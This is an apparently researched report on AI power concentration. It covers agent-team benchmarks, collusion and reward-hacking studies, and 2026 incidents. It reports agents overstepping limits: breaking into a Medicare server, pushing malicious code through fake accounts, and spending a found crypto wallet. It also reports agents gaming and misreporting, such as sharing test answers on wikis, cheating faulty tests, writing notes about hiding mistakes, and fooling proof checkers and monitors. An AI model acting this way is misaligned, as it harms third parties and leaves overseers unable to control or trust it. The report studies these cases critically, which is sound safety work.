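The most impressive successes are in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes dozens of agents, working under one researcher, that wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Dozens of other agents, directed by staff at the company Axiom Math, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that this work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of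 them minor.

Mathematics suits teams of agents unusually well. One agent can prove a small result and another can use it without knowing how the proof works, because the result is stated exactly. A program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each step, whoever wrote it. This removes much of the work of supervision, which is one of the main limits on human firms.

These projects are strong evidence that large AI teams can complete assigned work, but they don't show how much of the success came from coordination. Thousands of agents might search separately until one succeeds. In the Fermat and finite-groups projects, human mathematicians had already found the proofs and divided them into smaller results, so the agents started with a plan that had taken people decades to develop.

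An owner with many tasks that a program can check could therefore replace a large workforce with agents and a few human directors. This makes an AI workforce loyal to one person somewhat easier to imagine. But no program can check whether a ministry has treated citizens fairly the way it can check a proof, and most of the work of governing is similarly hard to check.

### Two agents on one program

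Agents do much worse when they have to work out for themselves how their tasks fit together. In January 2026, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested this with 652 programming tasks:

1. Two agents receive the same program, and each has to add a different feature.
2. They work on separate copies. They can send each other messages but cannot see each other's code.
3. The researchers merge the two sets of changes and run tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

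Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks that involved adding two features, about half the rate of a single agent adding both. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages made them less likely to edit the same lines but no more likely to succeed. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the cause. In 42%, an agent acted as though its partner's work did not exist, even though the partner had described it. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the other 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

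*CooperBench* contrasts this with human teams, which it says usually become more productive as they grow. But no human pairs took the test, and two programmers who couldn't see each other's code might also struggle. The single agent had the advantage of knowing both requirements from the start. So the test shows how much worse agents do when they divide a task, but not whether people's performance would drop less.

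### Have newer models solved the problem?

Newer models still perform much worse in pairs than alone, though better organisation can help. *Relic* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the *CooperBench* tasks. One agent completed 26, an ordinary pair completed 13, and a pair using *Relic*'s own system for organising agents completed 28. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but the rise from 13 to 28 suggests that much of the problem was how the agents worked together and that their developers can fix it.

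Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, found similar losses in November with Claude Opus 4.8. They gave two agents requests from different people who did not know about each other. For example, one person might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants it in descending order. A program can do both, but each agent might rewrite the same line to handle only its own request.

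| Type of task | One agent with both requests | Two agents unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|
| The requests need conflicting changes to the same code | 62% | 16% |
| The two pieces of code have to work together | 86% | 57% |

Telling agents that another agent existed made little difference. Letting them communicate recovered only a small part of the loss, partly because they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Agents that took turns did better, succeeding about half the time, but taking turns would be very slow with a hundred agents.

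The strongest models may handle larger teams better on other kinds of tasks. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for groups of robots or similar agents, found that average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable, while those for weaker models fell more sharply.

### When agents need to choose differently

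Sometimes a group does best when its members do different things. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, compared AI agents and people in a game of this kind. Each day, every player chooses one of two identical roads. A road's travel time is

minutes = 20 + 80 × (share of players who choose it)

Everyone travels for 60 minutes if the players split evenly between the two roads, and for 100 minutes if they all take the same one. The table gives average travel times for groups of 50 agents, all running the same small GPT model, and for groups of 20 people.

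| Information players received each day | Agents (minutes) | People (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | not tested |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 62 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 | not tested |
| The same tip, plus a warning that others might follow it | 95 | 62 |

With no report, almost all the agents switched roads every day, so the traffic jam moved with them. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road because each seemed to expect the others to leave it. When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but they rarely did, even after 100 rounds.

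Groups of people kept the roads nearly balanced. Some people usually followed the reports and others usually did the opposite. This may explain the balance, but the experiment did not test it. In mixed groups, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. When 5 people played with 15 agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

The result depends on the model. The same warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku and 5 for Gemini. Letting the original GPT model reason before choosing lowered its average from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its normal reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people played at a different time and for money.

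A single owner could avoid the problem by sending half the agents down each road. The danger is greater when many people separately hand decisions to copies of the same model, as they might when buying shares or booking scarce appointments. Those people could lose out to anyone who learned to predict the copies' choices.

The people in this game were strangers who couldn't talk to each other, so the game is weak evidence about human organisations, which have managers, habits and members who know each other. A fairer test would be to give an established company and a team of agents the same long project and budget, and record how much help the agents needed from people.

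### The wiki episode

In May and June 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents used small German-language wikis to help each other pass timed tests, without being asked to. Four independent researchers revealed this on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) say they believe this is the first documented case of AI agents cooperating in the real world on a site not designed for them.

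Each agent had to find numbers on public statistics websites and answer a series of related questions. In one test, it had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then 65 seconds for the next question. After the last question, the system deleted the agent's working environment, so it remembered nothing. But other agents were taking the same test slightly later. An agent on the fourth question could post what it had seen and how it had answered, and an agent still on the second could use that post to prepare.

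The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They discovered that the wikis accepted their edits anyway:

- **11 May:** Agents make their first known attempt to edit a public wiki.
- **24 May:** They begin posting on the main wiki, at first mostly lists of useful links.
- **16 June:** Activity jumps. Agents start addressing each other directly and sharing answers.
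- **19 June:** An agent notices that the wiki's administrator is deleting pages in alphabetical order. It makes a backup page whose name begins with "ZZZ", so that it will last longer.
- **20 June:** An agent posts a way around another of its restrictions. Fourteen minutes later, a second agent reports that it works.
- **21 June:** Computers linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time.
- **22 June:** The editing stops, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July.

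Agents made nearly all of the 14,591 revisions to 4,579 pages in the public record. The researchers inferred from the visits that OpenAI had found the wiki and probably intervened. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used.

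This was collusion in the sense used here, because the agents worked together against the rules of their tests. It is less clear how spontaneous it was. The programmer Simon Willison suggests the agents may have been in training at the time. If so, training could have rewarded those that used the wiki and taught later agents where to look. The agents' private reasoning could help settle this, but OpenAI has not released it.

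### Copying as a form of coordination

The wiki looked surprisingly organised, with popular meeting places, fashions in names and shared jargon. De Marzo and colleagues found that simple copying could explain most of this. They studied the 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the tests, and looked at three choices each agent made:

- **Where to write.** Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the list of recent edits. A page that took up a fifth of the list got about a fifth of the choices.
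- **What to call itself.** Agents built usernames from pieces of recent ones, such as "Agent", "Helper" and "Scout". Only 6% of the pieces were new.
- **How to phrase a message.** Agents mostly followed the wording already on the page. When the page and the recent edits elsewhere favoured different wording, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

They described the choice between two wordings, A and B, with a formula:

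chance of writing A = a + (1 − a − b) × (share of A on the page)

Here a is the chance that an agent writes A when it has seen only B, and b is the chance that it writes B when it has seen only A. For terms the agents had invented, both were small, and their sum averaged about 0.09. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.04, an agent uses A 96% of the time on a page that contains only A, and 5% of the time on a page that contains only B. Habits such as capitalisation were harder to change because the model already had a preference.

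A population like this is easy to steer because whoever writes first on a page can set the pattern for later agents, even without access to the model or its instructions. Most of these agents lasted only an hour or two and had only what they could read to guide them, whereas a human group usually has older members who remember doing things differently. The company that owned the agents, a rival or a prankster could exploit this weakness.

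The study measured where agents wrote and what words they used, so it doesn't show that they would accept a planted lie about the right answer. Its data also didn't show which pages the agents had read. Agents with the same model and task might choose similar words without copying each other, though this is less likely for terms that only made sense on the wiki.

### Offers to collude

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would collude if given the choice. The agents played two four-player games. In one, a card game, players bluff and challenge each other's bluffs. In the other, they gather apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a river. The experimenters offered an agent either a secret channel to another player or secret advice for the two of them, and said explicitly that this would be unfair to the rest.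 The other player also had to agree.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. When the experimenters described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the advice 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. Raising ethical concerns cut the larger models' acceptance rates to 16% or less.

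Four small models then played with the tools. In the card game, partners with a secret channel told each other their cards and promised not to challenge each other. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6% without the channel to 30.7% with it, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32.

These results show that many models will join a secret alliance when offered one, and that small models can use it well. They are weaker evidence about real organisations. Bluffing is part of the card game, so a model might reasonably treat a secret partner as part of it too. The experimenters also supplied the idea of colluding and the means to do it, whereas two AI pricing systems in real shops would have to find their own way to collude unless an owner or an attacker provided one.

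### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without making any agreement. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

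In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated. The record may have encouraged cheating partly by suggesting it was allowed and partly by showing agents how to do it.

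Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network was set up to cheat. Three rounds after cheating first appeared among the others, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a successful cheat. The experimenters planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

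Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to fool the proof checker, and others learned it from a shared library of accepted proofs. So even a proof checker makes supervision easy only while agents can't fool it. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, for example by warning others, but had no means of stopping the cheats. Agents in a group therefore don't always act together, even when many of them misbehave.

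The shared records that make AI teams efficient can therefore also spread their faults. An owner could limit this by removing cheats from the record instead of just marking them as rejected, but would first have to detect them.

### A shared aim that lasts

None of these agents clearly pursued a shared aim of their own for long. The wiki agents cooperated on passing their tests, and each had a practical reason to read the answers. It is harder to explain why an agent would leave answers for others, or protect a page from deletion, when it would soon stop running. The cause could be concern for the group, copying, or a habit from training that happened to help later agents. The record does not show which explanation is correct.

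In Vaid's experiments, cheating often didn't last. Of the agents that had seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%, close to the rate for agents that had seen an empty record. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated.

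The alliances in the card game lasted longer, continuing over 30 games, but the partners had the secret tool throughout to keep them working together. Agents seeking power together in the real world would have to recognise each other, remember their plan and keep to it even when one of them could do better by defecting. Most of these experiments used short tasks and agents with little or no lasting memory, so they are weak evidence about agents that work together for months.

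## Do AI systems deceive and exploit people without being told to?

AI agents have deceived people and broken into computer systems without anyone asking them to. In most of the documented cases, the agent was trying to finish a task people had given it. None of these cases clearly shows a system gathering power for later use.

The argument that misaligned systems could gain power depends on both what they can do and what they are disposed to do. The persuasion experiments measure ability, because researchers tell the model what to argue for. To measure disposition, researchers have to find out what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave but hasn't been told to. AISI considers this a significantly harder scientific problem.

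Misbehaviour can also have different aims. Suppose a hotel asks an agent to fill its rooms for one weekend. An agent that posts fake reviews is overreaching, because it uses forbidden methods to do its assigned task, and it has no reason to continue once the rooms are full. An agent that also keeps guests' passwords in case they are useful later is seeking power beyond its task. The distinction is less clear for long tasks, because power helps with almost any long-term aim. An overreaching agent with ten years to make the hotel profitable might behave much like a power-seeking one.

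### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it first tried permitted methods and failed. It then inferred that the target network got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and searched there for related projects. It chose one belonging to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test.

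Mythos 5 submitted a change that contained malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When a reviewer objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. It kept going until the run reached its length limit. The maintainer never approved the change.

AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind, much as OpenAI's agents had helped each other on the German wikis. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warns that in several cases only the vigilance of the people involved prevented it. Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according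 to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

The test conditions explain part of this behaviour. Some runs had faulty instructions that ruled out the only intended solution, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, though a human security tester would hardly need to be told. But Mythos 5 also acted this way in some runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

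### Did Mythos 5 think its victim was real?

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the incident would be a mistake about the facts and much weaker evidence that it was willing to harm people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at AISI by replaying the incident:

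1. They took a summary of the agent's work up to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks rely on such summaries when the full record becomes too long.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access.
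4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the task allowed it.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task's limits. But in every simulation run, it continued the attack or at least prepared to, even with all 16 additions. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" lowered it substantially, to 3 of 25 runs.

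So Mythos 5 mostly obeyed an explicit prohibition but did not stop on its own when it had good evidence that someone would be hurt. This is worrying, but a system determined to resist human control would probably have ignored the prohibition too. The replays also began when the attack was well under way. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early made models less likely to attack, but that they almost never stopped once they had started.

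Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at why Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was simulated. Most often, it pointed to a file showing that the project used AI coding tools, but many human programmers use these too. Sometimes it argued that dates in 2026 proved the environment was artificial, although it really was 2026. Its clearly invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

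They suspect that training favoured reasoning that helps a model finish its tasks, but concede that their evidence is fairly indirect because they lack information about the training. They also relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify. If they are right, such reasoning would also make misconduct harder to catch. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

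Other models also behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

### Why did newer models attack less?

AISI then placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

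| Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they suspected their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. If this suspicion made them cautious, their results may not show how they would behave when they don't suspect a test.

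GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful on the real internet, but its attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if no real people were affected.

The newer Claude models mostly held back because they reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 more often gave up because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's perfect score may therefore reflect inability more than unwillingness.

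Rates vary widely between tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. Both tests showed an improvement, but neither reliably estimates how often a model would misbehave elsewhere.

### OpenAI's misconduct cases

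By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its models, most of them from May or June, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The best-known victim in these cases was a public institution.

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It then read parts of the system's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept a way back in.

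An OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. The prime minister's office found out nine days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", Fortune reports.

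The agent seems to have broken in only to answer its research question. But neither the company nor the government noticed the intrusion for weeks, so an agent with longer-term goals might have had time to pursue them.

In another case, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to pay for something it needed. It first questioned whether it had permission but, like Mythos 5, found a convenient way around its own objection, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

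Two sets of notes that AI systems wrote to themselves come closer to the behaviour that takeover arguments predict. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes a version of Astra that used notes 27 times during training to tell its later self to feel no obligation to be subservient. GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about concealing mistakes, including "Be transparent only if asked".

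Hiding a mistake can earn a better score on a task, so the second set of notes may be ordinary cheating. The first set is harder to explain that way, but its wording resembles prompts people have used to make chatbots ignore their rules, so the model might have been imitating text it had seen. Even if it was, its notes can still affect what a later agent does.

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so the total does not show how common they are. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from tests and training, for signs that its models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents and no others as severe. This suggests serious cases are rare, though an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four. The larger search did not cover the AISI incident.

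In at least one case outside a developer's tests, an autonomous agent tried to coerce someone over a very small matter. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. The case is weaker evidence about what agents do unprompted if the agent's owner had given it a combative personality.

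### Arguing for harm when asked

The research organisation FAR.AI measures a different disposition, a model's willingness to persuade when told to, with its Attempt to Persuade Eval (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025, *It's the Thought that Counts*). One model is instructed to persuade a second, which plays the listener, and a third judges whether the first tried. The topics range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories, undermining human control and serious crimes. The test counts attempts whether or not they would work, so the researchers do not have to expose real people to harmful arguments.

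Many models often complied with requests to argue for harmful ends, and prompts designed to get around their safety training could make them comply more often. This matters most for the view that AI gives power to its owners and users, because someone who wanted to spread a harmful idea could ask a model for help. It is much weaker evidence about misaligned systems, because a perfectly obedient model with no aims of its own would do badly on this test.

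A model could also refuse every harmful request and still deceive people to complete a harmless task. Mythos 5 gave mostly correct answers about the harm of an attack once it had enough information, but attacked anyway. A model's answers to direct questions can therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves hours into a difficult task.

### Where unintended aims could come from

Much of AI agents' training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, suspects that this training rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating. If the grader fails to detect a cheat, it gives a good score, and similar cheats become more likely. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model took 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and the automated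 grader did not consistently mark this as wrong.

A model trained this way might learn only a few particular tricks, or it might learn a more general aim of doing whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this general aim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. For example, a model might learn that users prefer short answers but its grader rewards long ones. Versions from later in the run were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader rewarded.

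This study is some of the most direct evidence that a system can acquire aims nobody intended, which is the first premise of the takeover argument. The aim appeared to strengthen during fairly ordinary training. But the study covered one run of one model, and developers normally add safety training before release. Seeking good scores is also very different from seeking to control society. A reward-seeking model would have reason to influence people mainly when they could affect its score, for example by grading its work or deciding how to grade it.

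### Loopholes in law and finance

Laws and contracts have weaknesses too. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier defines a hack as a use of a system that its rules permit but its designers did not intend. A tax-avoidance scheme is one example. Schneier argues that AI could search tax codes and financial regulations for loopholes, much as it searches software for vulnerabilities, and find them faster than governments could close them.

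People would sometimes ask an AI to deceive or exploit others, but it could also do so without being told to, by finding a loophole its instructions left open. Schneier compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI told to maximise an engine's performance and pass the test might invent the same trick without its engineers realising.

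The incidents of 2026 show that agents exploit software without being asked, but the evidence on law mostly concerns loopholes that people asked models to find. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, had language models analyse, complete and invent strategies for reducing American taxes. One of the models' strategies was entirely new. The researchers hope tax agencies will use such models to find loopholes first, but a wealthy taxpayer's advisers could use them too.

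Loopholes in law may be harder to exploit than those in software, because a court can reject a scheme that follows the wording of a law but defeats its purpose, whereas a computer executes any valid command. But a court case can take years. Someone who found many loopholes at once could gain a lot before the first ruling, especially if they had enough money to use them on a large scale.

### Power-seeking, persistence or artefacts of testing?

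Some writers see this misconduct as an early sign of power-seeking. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, argues that models already use "early forms of instrumental convergence" to complete tasks despite their restrictions. This fairly describes their methods, since agents obtained accounts, access and money because these were useful, as Bostrom's argument predicts. But they generally did so for the task at hand, and there is little sign in the published cases that they were accumulating these resources for anything else.

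Most of the cases look more like over-persistence, in which agents keep pursuing an assigned task when they should stop. AISI concluded that its agents took unsanctioned actions to solve the challenge. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic is "fairly confident" that hidden goals did not cause similar misconduct by early versions of another model, Claude Mythos Preview.

This explanation is only partly reassuring. If a politician told an over-persistent agent to win an election, the agent might invent voters or threaten a journalist unprompted. The politician would gain power and could truthfully deny having ordered these acts.

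Test conditions could also have caused the behaviour in these cases. Developers had often switched off safeguards, and in hacking challenges, attacking something could reasonably seem part of the task. These conditions are probably a large part of why the rates were so high. They are a less convincing explanation for the Medicare breach, because that agent's task was to research medical spending, and they do not explain the attack on the matplotlib maintainer. Models can also mistake real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model has written that nothing is real.

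Experiments could help to distinguish these explanations, because they predict different behaviour:

| Situation | Power-seeking | Over-persistence | Artefact of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can easily finish its task honestly | Misconduct may continue | Misconduct mostly stops | Misconduct mostly stops |
| The agent finds passwords or contacts that are useless for its task | It keeps or uses them | It ignores them | It ignores them |
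| The agent does difficult everyday work with safeguards on | Misconduct may continue | Misconduct continues | Misconduct mostly stops |

The second situation is the most informative about hidden aims, especially if agents with unrelated tasks kept collecting the same kinds of access. But a patient power-seeking system that recognised the experiment would ignore the passwords, just as a harmless one would. Newer models recognise tests more often, so a good result is becoming harder to trust. Records of ordinary work would avoid some of this problem if investigators could search them for misconduct that the agents had justified in their own reasoning.

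## Can rival systems, institutions and safeguards keep power dispersed?

Influence becomes lasting control only when nobody can correct, replace or remove whoever has it. Competing AI suppliers, courts and elections can prevent that, but someone has to notice the problem first, and institutions often act slowly. Technical safeguards look weaker so far. Labelling AI messages barely reduces their effect, one sentence of instructions can make a model hide that it is an AI, and many defences against AI swarms are only proposals.

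### Would rival AI systems expose each other?

If one company's assistant misled its users, another company's assistant could correct it. Equally able systems might then keep each other honest, much as opposing lawyers do in court. For this to work, there would have to be:

- rivals with different aims, so that at least one has a reason to expose the falsehood
- access to the same audience
- an audience that can tell which side is right

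Competing AI companies have a reason to expose lies about each other's products. They have much less reason when both gain from the lie, such as a claim that regulating AI would ruin the economy. Their assistants may also share a slant that neither company chose, or collude. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, ten of twelve models almost always accepted a secret alliance.

A rival system can answer an advertisement or a speech, but not a private conversation it never sees. Users could paste the advice they get into a second assistant, but many would do so only if they already doubted it.

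The audience's judgement is the hardest requirement to assess. Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners could barely detect false claims, but those listeners heard only one side. Debate experiments are closer to the rival-AI argument because the judge hears both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two debaters defended opposite statements before a judge for three rounds, without being allowed to concede. People corrected their judgements, but weaker AI models did not. This is encouraging for human judges, but it suggests that a small, cheap AI would be a poor referee between two stronger ones.

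*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured, and interpreted this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This evidence is weak because the debates were about subjective questions with no right answer. *Advising or Convincing?* later found that models could argue at full strength for positions they did not hold.

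People can learn whether to trust an adviser if they get the right answers from another source. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who saw the right answer after each conversation followed a reliable AI 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without the answers, people trusted a reliable AI no more than an unreliable one. Participants had only one adviser each, so the study did not test rivals. But it suggests that a second AI would help most when it points to evidence people can check themselves, such as a court record or bank statement.

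Even a rival that people trust no more than the first AI could help. In the example of the politician's aide, one accusation should raise her suspicion from 2% to about 6%, and an equally credible denial from an independent source would bring it back to 2%. Such denials protect people from unlikely accusations, but they don't help when the deceiver only wants to create doubt. If two AI systems argue endlessly about whether officials counted the votes fairly, the confusion may be enough to let a government ignore the result.

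Rival systems may also differ in ability. Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that AI should make finding the truth much cheaper for everyone, but that the most powerful could still pull ahead because they have more data and could pay for millions of copies of an AI to investigate a question. She expects journalists and the public to have good tools, but companies or governments to keep the best ones for themselves.

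### What institutions can do

Institutions can limit power without catching every lie. Voters can remove a government in an election even if nobody proves it misled them. A newspaper can reveal a secret deal, and a court can then declare it unlawful.

Competition law can stop a dominant supplier from buying its last serious rival. That matters because, as in the airport vote example, a supplier gains little leverage by refusing to serve one side if that side can switch to a model that is almost as good.

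Dividing authority between institutions helps for a similar reason. If a ministry, the parliament and the courts all use the same AI, one slanted model can mislead all of them, whereas with different suppliers each has some chance of catching the others' mistakes. Hadshar particularly wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have excellent AI, so that the executive branch doesn't gain an advantage over the bodies meant to check it.

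A recent American case shows that courts can still restrain a government in a dispute about AI. In *A court affirms an AI lab's right to say no*, Linford (2026) reports that a federal judge overturned the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in August 2026. The judge found that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation and that the company's refusal of military uses was protected speech. The ruling makes it harder for a government to force a supplier to obey, but it does not protect the public from the supplier. A supplier might try to use the same right to defend its choice of which political positions its model will argue for.

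### Will institutions have enough time?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, even if the technology keeps improving quickly. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, but clinical trials still take years. If power also shifts gradually, voters, judges and regulators should have time to respond.

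They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that people who simply defend the status quo also block useful changes. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of defences, not just better-aligned models or tighter control over who has them. They consider resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. Paper ballots are a simple example, because officials can recount them if someone spreads a false story about hacked voting machines.

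Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Governing is open-ended too, so the gap is some reason to expect AI to take it over slowly. But the gap could close, and a leader could put AI in charge of work it does badly.

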